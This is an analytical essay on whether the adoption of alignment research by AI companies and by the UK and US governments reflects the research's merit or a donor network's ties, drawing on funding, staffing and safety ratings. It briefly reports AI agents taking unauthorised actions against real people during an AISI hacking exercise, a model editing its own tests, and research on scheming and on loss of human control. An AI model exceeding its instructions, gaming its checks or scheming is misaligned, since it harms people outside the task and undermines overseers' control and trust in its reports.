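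*OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports larger sums, but the article is AI-written and should be treated with caution. It reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on health and on making society resilient to AI, approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, and has paid out several hundred million. The foundation says its "AI Resilience" programme supports practical technical solutions that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. This could include alignment research, but also much work on cyberattacks or disease.

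If 1% of Anthropic's $248 billion in shares and pledges eventually reached alignment research, that would be about $2.5 billion, more than twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The 1% figure is hypothetical, and donors will have many other causes to choose from, including global health and animal welfare. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) also cites a historian of philanthropy who said that few technology executives have ever managed to give away most of their money.

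Money that arrives in 2027 cannot explain why anyone adopted alignment research in 2023, but it could make future agreement harder to interpret, because Anthropic's shareholders have a financial interest in what researchers find. Their shares would probably lose much of their value if researchers showed convincingly that nobody could make more capable models safe. Future-method claims would therefore need particularly careful checking if shareholders paid for the research. Many employees choosing their own causes might support a wider range of views than one foundation does, but they share an employer, and the value of their gifts depends on its share price.

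The old and new patrons also overlap. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes their private financial interest, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, how much it can give away depends partly on Anthropic's success. Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

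### Does adoption fall as ties weaken?

If the research persuaded companies on its merits, adoption should depend mainly on what their engineers could see in their own models, regardless of who founded or funded them. If shared networks explain adoption better, it should be strongest at Anthropic and weaker at companies with more distant ties to the original funders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, had all published frameworks by the end of 2025, so publication doesn't help decide between these explanations. Governments had asked for the frameworks, and a company could comply by writing a weak one.

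Arb Research compared five of the six companies on measures that vary more. It gives an upper limit on the share of each company's employees who work on safety, and a safety score that averages three outside ratings.

| Company | Main ties to the field's early donors and institutes | Safety staff | Average safety score | Leaders' stated chance of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, first investors, Karnofsky | under 5% | 51% | 25% |
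| OpenAI | 2017 grant and board seat, early researchers | under 3% | 33% | about 2% |
| Google DeepMind | First investor met through MIRI's founder, some senior staff | under 3% | 27% | over 5% |
| xAI | Musk's early donation to the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks as adviser | under 1% | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | None prominent | under 2% | 17% | about 0% |
| Microsoft | Indirect, as an investor in OpenAI | not compared | not compared | not compared |

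The scores fall as ties weaken, which supports the network reading. If the scores were unrelated to ties, the five companies would appear in this order only about once in 60 times. But that figure assumes the ties were ranked before the scores were known. Anyone who ranks them after seeing the scores can make the two agree. For example, xAI could reasonably be placed above Google DeepMind because Musk had donated to the field. The staff figures are even rougher. Meta describes safety as integrated into its other research, which makes its safety staff hard to count.

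Another explanation is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest models in 2025. Their engineers had more chances to see serious failures, and governments watched them more closely, so they might have done more about safety even without any ties. Five companies are too few to separate the two causes reliably.

The ratings are also not very independent of the network. One comes from SaferAI, whose founder, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study of the field's donors with Schiff. Another comes from the Future of Life Institute, and the third from Zach Stein-Perlman, a safety researcher who tracks the companies' promises. These raters share many of the field's ideas about what a responsible company does, so they may give more credit for practices that the field invented. But they don't seem simply to reward their friends. Musk gave the institute its first large donation, and xAI still came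 joint last.

xAI is the most awkward case for the network reading. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years and put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Hendrycks advised the company, yet it had the smallest share of safety staff. OpenAI's leaders put the chance at only about 2%, and their company scored almost twice as high as xAI. Worry about AI at the top of a company is evidently not enough to produce much safety work. This also weakens the argument from the founders' conviction, because two companies whose leaders expressed similar fears ended up at opposite ends of the table.

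In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to study how people could control systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike moved to Anthropic. A year and a half later, Arb Research found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. So work on future systems shrank when committed people left, as the network reading predicts. Yet in 2026, long after they had left, OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release after seeing faults in its own models.

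This difference is probably more informative than the ranking. Companies with very different ties all trained their models on human feedback, and OpenAI acted on visible failures without needing its early safety researchers to insist. The share of staff working on safety and the amount of long-term research, which bring less immediate commercial return, depended more on who worked at the company and what its leaders chose to fund. Adoption by companies is therefore reasonable independent evidence for claims about present models, but much of the support for claims about future methods still comes from people who believed them before joining the companies.

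Microsoft's recent actions may become a better test, because the company is tied to the original patrons mainly through OpenAI. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The first requirement is close to what MIRI's researchers called corrigibility, and the second addresses the same failure seen in the software model that edits its own tests.

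Microsoft could have taken these ideas from OpenAI, from the field's writings, or from the many reports of misbehaving agents that year. The reports would be the most independent source, since Microsoft would then have been responding to events rather than to an argument it had read. It also sells software to businesses, which have obvious reasons to want AI that obeys them.

Microsoft has given up very little for the code so far. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. A model that stops when it can't finish a job within the rules will sometimes look worse to customers than one that quietly breaks the rules. If Microsoft trains its models to stop in such cases, and keeps doing so after losing sales to products that break the rules, its adoption of the code will be much better evidence than the draft is.

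## The UK AI Security Institute

A government does not sell chatbots, so it lacks the commercial reason companies had for taking up alignment research. If officials examined the research and decided it was sound, their judgement should be more independent than a company's. Britain is the best test case because it set up the first state institute for testing advanced AI models and has kept it going under three prime ministers.

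### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that even they were surprised by the pace of development.

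The spending was announced in April, before the meeting in May, so the meeting cannot have prompted it. But the announcement was largely about building up British capability in AI, and the three executives may well have helped shift the taskforce's focus towards the dangers of AI. If so, the companies whose models the institute tests helped persuade the government to test them.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. The taskforce, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, argued in its first progress report that "a neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the taskforce's first seven advisers. Three worked in national security and one was a doctor. The others were Yoshua Bengio, the investor Matt Clifford and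 Paul Christiano. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Computer Weekly, and had also advised Open Philanthropy.

The taskforce's nine research partners were closer to the field. At least four (ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the think tank RAND) had received money from Open Philanthropy. Officials could therefore hear about the threats from people outside the field, but they relied heavily on the field for ways to measure those threats. Some recruits came from elsewhere. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that it had hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, alongside Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI.

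Sunak announced the permanent institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It had 23 technical researchers by the following February, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), and the AI Security Institute now reports more than 100 technical staff. The 2025 headcount included only 51 people across all government bodies. The figures probably differ because the institute has grown and many of its staff study misuse, such as cyberattacks.

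The institute's ordinary budget of about £60 million a year is roughly £1 in every £20,000 the British government spends. A minister could approve this amount as a precaution without being convinced that the research was sound.

### Where the leaders came from

Nine people have held the institute's main leadership and research posts. A leader counts as having an earlier tie if, before joining the institute or its taskforce, they worked for a frontier company, or worked for or advised an organisation that relied on the original patrons. Most career details come from official biographies, such as *Adam Beaumont* and *Nate Burnikell*, and from AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott* and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

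| Leader | Main post | Earlier career | Earlier tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor and entrepreneur | Unclear |
| Ollie Ilott | Founding director | Prime minister's office, Covid strategy, Brexit talks | None known |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | None known |
| Henry de Zoete | Director from August 2026 | Government adviser, start-up founder | None known |
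| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer, later co-director | Civil servant on Covid and Ukraine programmes | None known |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Led OpenAI's governance team | Yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Yes |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Oxford neuroscientist who also worked at DeepMind | Yes |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford computer scientist | None known |

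Three of the nine had a clear tie, and Hogarth would make four if his investments included a frontier company. Three is a minimum, since short biographies rarely mention grants. A looser definition would also include people such as De Zoete, whose company went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2018, when Sam Altman ran it.

How the ties are distributed matters more than how many there are. Three of the four people who led the technical work had ties, while none of the four directors is known to have had any. Civil servants and security officials ran the institute, but people from the companies largely decided what it should study and how. The directors' support is independent evidence only if they could check what their scientists told them. They could fairly easily check a test that showed a model breaking into a computer, but they could hardly check a theory about systems that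 nobody has built.

People have since moved from government to industry too. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs noted that he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. Clifford also took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the public research agency ARIA. Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government what checks it had made for conflicts of interest. These jobs came too late to explain the decisions of 2023, but officials who hope to work for a company may be reluctant to offend it.

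### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The institute mainly tests models, but it also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The fund launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By the time it announced its first 60 grants in 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money.

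The Alignment Project lists sixteen backers. Five are public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, and four are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The rest are mostly philanthropies and investment funds, including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures but not Coefficient Giving.

The events dataset seems to count all of this as government money. At $1.25 to the pound, the £100 million from 2023 and the project's £27 million add up to about $159 million, which is the dataset's figure for the institute. The error is small in a total of hundreds of millions, but it matters when the funding is used as evidence, because anyone who counts both OpenAI's adoption of alignment research and this fund as the British government's adoption counts part of OpenAI's money twice.

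"Government funding" here means that the state organises the fund, adds some of the money and supervises the choice of projects. The institute's staff, expert reviewers and a moderation board narrowed more than 800 applicants from 42 countries to 101 and then to 60. This is still better than letting the companies pick researchers who suit them. But the institute also tests these companies' models, and the companies can withdraw both their money and their models whenever they like.

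For the companies, the sums are too small to count as costly adoption. The project's stated premise is that today's methods of training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow", so OpenAI and Anthropic are funding a search for replacements for their own methods. This is consistent with what some of their researchers have said publicly, and it hardly suggests that the companies regard the science as mature.

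The grants have brought in researchers known for their work in other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems. They are asking, among other things, whether designers could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict the kind of model that training will produce.

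Such researchers have little need for the field's approval, so their interest is some evidence that the field has problems worth working on. The offer of up to £1 million weakens that evidence, and their interest does not show whether they will succeed. Not all of the grantees are new to the field. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, who advises both the institute and the Alignment Project.

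### Why the chief scientist left

In June 2026 Irving left to found Resolution with members of the institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. He had led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the government, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. He worked at OpenAI while Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was still running. Resolution's only initial funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

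The foundation promised $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The foundation confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The full $160 million is nearly five times the size of the Alignment Project, which divided its money among 60 teams.

Resolution acknowledges that joining a company would have given its researchers better access to models and let them see how those models are trained. Its founders gave two reasons for staying outside. They might find only obstacles, and in that case "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also believe that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few ideas, almost all of them experimental, and that urgent work on current models would pull the founders away from anything else.

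They want reasons for confidence that exist before anyone trains a superintelligence. One example is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure will make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough time and data. Researchers have proved such results for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks. Instead, it plans to assume that training behaves in certain ways, prove what follows, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

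This leaves a large gap between a proof and a working product. For instance, a theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy for both models in a debate, but the proof would not help if ordinary training never led the models to that strategy. Resolution's founders raise this problem and say that all of their bets could fail. One heading in their announcement reads "Alignment is not on track", but beneath it they make the weaker claim that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready in time.

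Irving's career fits the network reading very well. He worked for a company that the field's main donor supported, then for the government, and then for an organisation that the same donor funds. When he left the government, part of its alignment team went with him. The government evidently could not keep the experts it had hired once a donor offered them more freedom and far more money.

But Irving's move is poor evidence that the government was merely endorsing the donor's views. He spent more than two years at an institute that tested leading models before release, and he left critical of the companies' methods. People with this background might be expected to overstate the danger, and Irving now raises money by citing that danger. However, they have much less reason to belittle the methods that built their reputations, and RLHF helped build Irving's.

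The institute's next decisions will show how far the government itself, rather than the people it hired, is committed to alignment research. Rebuilding the team and funding another round of grants mostly with public money would be a stronger sign of commitment than the first round was. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise the institute's record but list becoming a research funder among the distractions it should avoid.

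### Signs of independence

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Summerfield and colleagues, writing as staff of the institute, criticised research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A body that only repeated what the field believes would be unlikely to attack the field's evidence.

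The ape researchers had been impressed by examples such as a chimpanzee that seemed to combine signs into new phrases. Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim, later reviewed the video recordings and found that Nim was mostly imitating signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many relied on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions, had no clear theory of what scheming was, and described models in terms suited to human minds. Summerfield and colleagues also noted a risk of groupthink, because a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of these papers and already expected very powerful AI soon.

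This is good evidence that the institute tolerates dissent, and that a past job at a frontier company doesn't determine what someone concludes, since Summerfield is one of the three leaders with such a tie. The criticism also bears directly on the field's intellectual maturity, because a mature field would already have agreed on controls and definitions. But the authors did not conclude that scheming was impossible or not worth studying, and their criticism applies less to the simpler prediction that models will game their grading.

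The institute has since produced its own evidence that models misbehave. In July 2026 it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI published its *Incident Report* a week after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The office of US Representative Casar cited the incident in a letter demanding answers from Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 model had powered the agents.

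The report is more credible because it embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic, since the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The institute also sells no models, so its finding adds some evidence beyond OpenAI's accounts of its own agents. This is the kind of confirmation one would want from an adopter for the claim that capable agents will exceed their instructions.

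Political support for the institute has lasted too. Sunak's Conservative government created it, Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it, and Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, publicly credited Sunak with founding it. Support clearly didn't depend on one prime minister. But only one of the two handovers was between parties, and a government could easily keep the institute for reasons unrelated to alignment, since it is cheap and gives Britain influence abroad.

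Labour ministers renamed the institute but kept the alignment problem on its agenda. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle, then science secretary, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The new name did suggest a narrower purpose, and MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted Beaumont's later appointment as a move away from safety.

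Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help, as a sign of the institute's success. These bodies may be useful, but governments that copied Britain with its help add little to the evidence that its judgment was correct.

### Seventeen days without new models

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on voluntary cooperation, which companies gave readily for a while. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A government spokesperson said the institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

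By 9 September, however, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic had made the model available only to a group of American organisations. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. An official explained, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

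The timing was awkward because the companies had just released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The commonly cited 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. The request must have come before the first report, and Anthropic's gap had lasted at least a month by the second. Nobody involved said the institute's tests were poor, so the episode is not evidence against them. But it shows that the companies' cooperation was never a reliable endorsement of the tests, because it could stop for reasons of American policy.

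Dependence on companies' goodwill could also influence what the institute publishes, because it may need to ask a company it has just criticised for its next model. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after the institute's incident report. There is no evidence that the two were connected, and Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access. To its credit, the institute published the report despite this risk, but outsiders can't know whether it has softened or delayed other findings.

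Parliament has also had trouble questioning the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and heard nothing definite until September, when the institute offered a date on which MPs would be away. A law giving the institute a right to test models would be a much politically riskier form of adoption than its current budget, since ministers would risk a quarrel with the companies and with Washington.

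### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about how fast AI was advancing (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Neither had known earlier ties to the original patrons or frontier companies. Irving had left by then. Leung had given up her full-time post for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). If the institute's concern about losing control of AI had depended on Irving and Leung, it should have faded.

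Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. Their main conclusion was that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they were highly uncertain about this too.

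Some coverage made the letter sound more confident than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes to the letter the statement that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after he has finished quoting.

In the passage most relevant to judging the field, quoted in the same article, the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They therefore tentatively accepted that the danger might be real but declined to vouch for the claim about future methods. A government body that had adopted the field's ideas uncritically could also have accepted the danger. Declining to vouch for future methods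 is harder to explain as promotion of the field, although doubt about those methods is also a good argument for giving the institute more money.

The letter was not entirely independent of the companies or the field. The directors relied on staff trained in alignment research, and the Alignment Project, then run by Irving's team, had already described today's methods as likely insufficient. Burnham said his warning drew on conversations with leading companies, including Anthropic, and on the institute's advice. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the directors signed their letter.

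## The United States: fellowships, a safety institute and a change of government

Every British government since 2023 has supported the AI Security Institute, so nobody knows how it would fare under ministers who distrusted the people behind it. The United States has come closer to such a test. Under President Joe Biden, people funded by the original patrons helped write AI policy. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office with advisers who opposed Biden's policy and, in many cases, the people who had shaped it. If the patrons' network was the main reason for the US government's interest in AI safety, that interest should have faded as the network lost influence.

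### Who pays a Horizon fellow

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed about $2.9 million to a fellowship that placed fifteen people in jobs on AI or biosecurity policy. Ten went to think tanks and five went into government, with two in the Senate and one each in the Defense Department, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The programme then became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate non-profit.

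Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, explained how the fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows spend about ten weeks learning part-time how Washington makes policy. They then talk to offices that might host them, and fellows and offices choose each other. Matched fellows work full time for one or two years in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. Horizon pays their salaries and the hosts direct their work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. A 2026 notice from Rutgers University gives a range of $78,000 to more than $190,000.

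A senator's office pays nothing for the specialist it gets through a fellowship, so this form of adoption shows that the office wanted help with AI, but very little about what the senator thinks of alignment research.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised an October 2023 Politico investigation, which found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and each of his three main allies on the subject had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. A fourth fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network's concern with long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

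Zwetsloot defended Horizon by saying that government badly needs technical staff and struggles to hire them. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. Some of its fellows' work had nothing to do with AI. One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks.

Open Philanthropy's grant page lists all fifteen of the first fellows and their hosts, although Lazzaro called the influence covert. The programme was also small by Washington's standards. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of the first group of fellows. A fellow who drafts a senator's questions may have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting, but given the difference in spending, it is hard to believe that the donors were the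 only ones with influence in Congress.

This is a good answer to the accusation that donors gave the fellows orders, but a weaker one to the problem of selection, because a donor who pays to train people who already share its worries doesn't need to give orders. Horizon's funding has at least broadened. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which gave $11.8 million, or 39%.

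### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Open Philanthropy also funded the organisations that some officials came from. In January 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy's grants had reached $97 million by 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding.

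Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined Biden's White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits, which usually keep paying their salaries. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, which they don't for a fellow on Horizon's payroll.

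Matheny left the White House in 2022 and became head of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another of $10.5 million that October. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose. He used part of the money to train people in technology policy and part to fund research for policymakers.

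Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Shortly before, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

In a hostile letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, asked Matheny to explain RAND's role. Cruz cited a Politico report from December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. That section required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write safety standards and developers of powerful models to report their safety test results. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations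 for some provisions.

Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September. RAND may have known by then what the order would contain, which weakens the overlap as evidence of RAND's influence. Cruz's larger claim, that the order was part of a plan to censor Americans, goes far beyond his evidence. But Matheny's own remark supports the narrower claim that RAND influenced the order.

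RAND's involvement can't explain the whole order, which opens with concerns about fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. Many groups with no link to the original patrons had campaigned on these subjects. The parts closest to alignment research were the testing rules and a definition of dangerous models that included those able to evade human control by deception. RAND reportedly helped to draft section 4, so the testing rules in that section are little evidence of what independent officials would have concluded.

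### The capture charge

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Cruz argued that large AI companies were shaping Biden's policy from the inside and "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda". He reasoned that expensive tests do less harm to a rich company than to a new competitor. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Matheny was one of the five members of the trust that oversees the company. The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, accused organisations funded by Open Philanthropy of building a "pipeline" into the administration for people such as Paul Christiano.

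Others besides conservatives were concerned about the fellowships. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funders had an interest.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls Open Philanthropy, so Cruz overstated the connection when he called it the companies' "charitable arm". But Moskovitz had money in Anthropic while his foundation was paying for AI policy work, and a judge with a similar interest in a case would have had to step aside.

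Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner, which had obtained the documents about his hiring, acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. That seems the more likely explanation for most of the officials involved. For example, Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep the restrictions. The restrictions would have benefited Anthropic, but also anyone who wanted to keep China behind in AI.

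Whether these officials acted from conviction or self-interest matters little for judging the research, because either way they didn't come to agree with the patrons independently.

### Three names and four heads

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of NIST, to test advanced models. Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024. He had advised Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and according to Transformer he is married to a senior AI adviser there. He was also among the best-qualified people in the country for the job, and few qualified candidates had no ties to the donors.

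Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left soon after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In 2025 the new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it continued to test models. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

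In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, which it oversees. He was out within days. A department official told The Daily Signal only that it had "decided to move in a different direction". Unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them about the appointment. According to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), The Hill reported that the White House had forced Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason.

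The timing makes the Anthropic explanation convincing. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company until the end of the week to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, as the Brookings Institution recounts. The reported objection was therefore to a company in open conflict with the government, not to the donors. Christiano was much closer to the donors than Burns was, yet he served for most of a year under an administration that was supposedly purging people like him. Transformer still described him as the centre's head of safety after Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025.

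Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. The department gave no reason, though PYMNTS relays a report that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the new name is not evidence that the government endorses alignment researchers' oldest concern. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. That is roughly 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Horizon alone received about as much per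 year between 2022 and 2024.

The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that political staff will suppress or soften unwelcome findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

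Now that the centre has stopped publishing its test results, other governments can still copy its decision to test models but can't see what the tests find. This reduces the centre's value as evidence more than its small budget does.

### What Trump's officials dropped and kept

Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office, Fortune (2025) reported. This ended the requirement for developers to report their safety tests. He assigned David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and other officials to draw up a new AI plan. Sacks and his colleagues thought Biden's safety measures were far too burdensome. The administration later also withdrew a rule restricting chip exports.

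The repeal is only weak evidence that the new officials examined the case for safety testing and rejected it. New presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders, and Trump had political reasons to repeal this one whatever its merits. Still, most of the field's arguments and much of its research were available in January 2025, and they did not persuade the incoming officials to keep the requirement.

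The testing centre survived, as did much of the network around it. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025 for Matheny to spend. Horizon is still recruiting, and lists the White House, the Commerce Department and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) among its past hosts, though some of those placements may date from Biden's time. The change of government was therefore an imperfect natural experiment. It reduced the network's influence without removing it, and AI models became far more capable during the same period, so we can't attribute what came next to the change in personnel alone.

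By May 2026 the administration was considering an order on testing models before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said companies should release AI systems only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta lobbied against the order, and that Trump backed off.

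Trump signed a smaller version in June. It asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order seeks access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release and explicitly disclaims any licence requirement.

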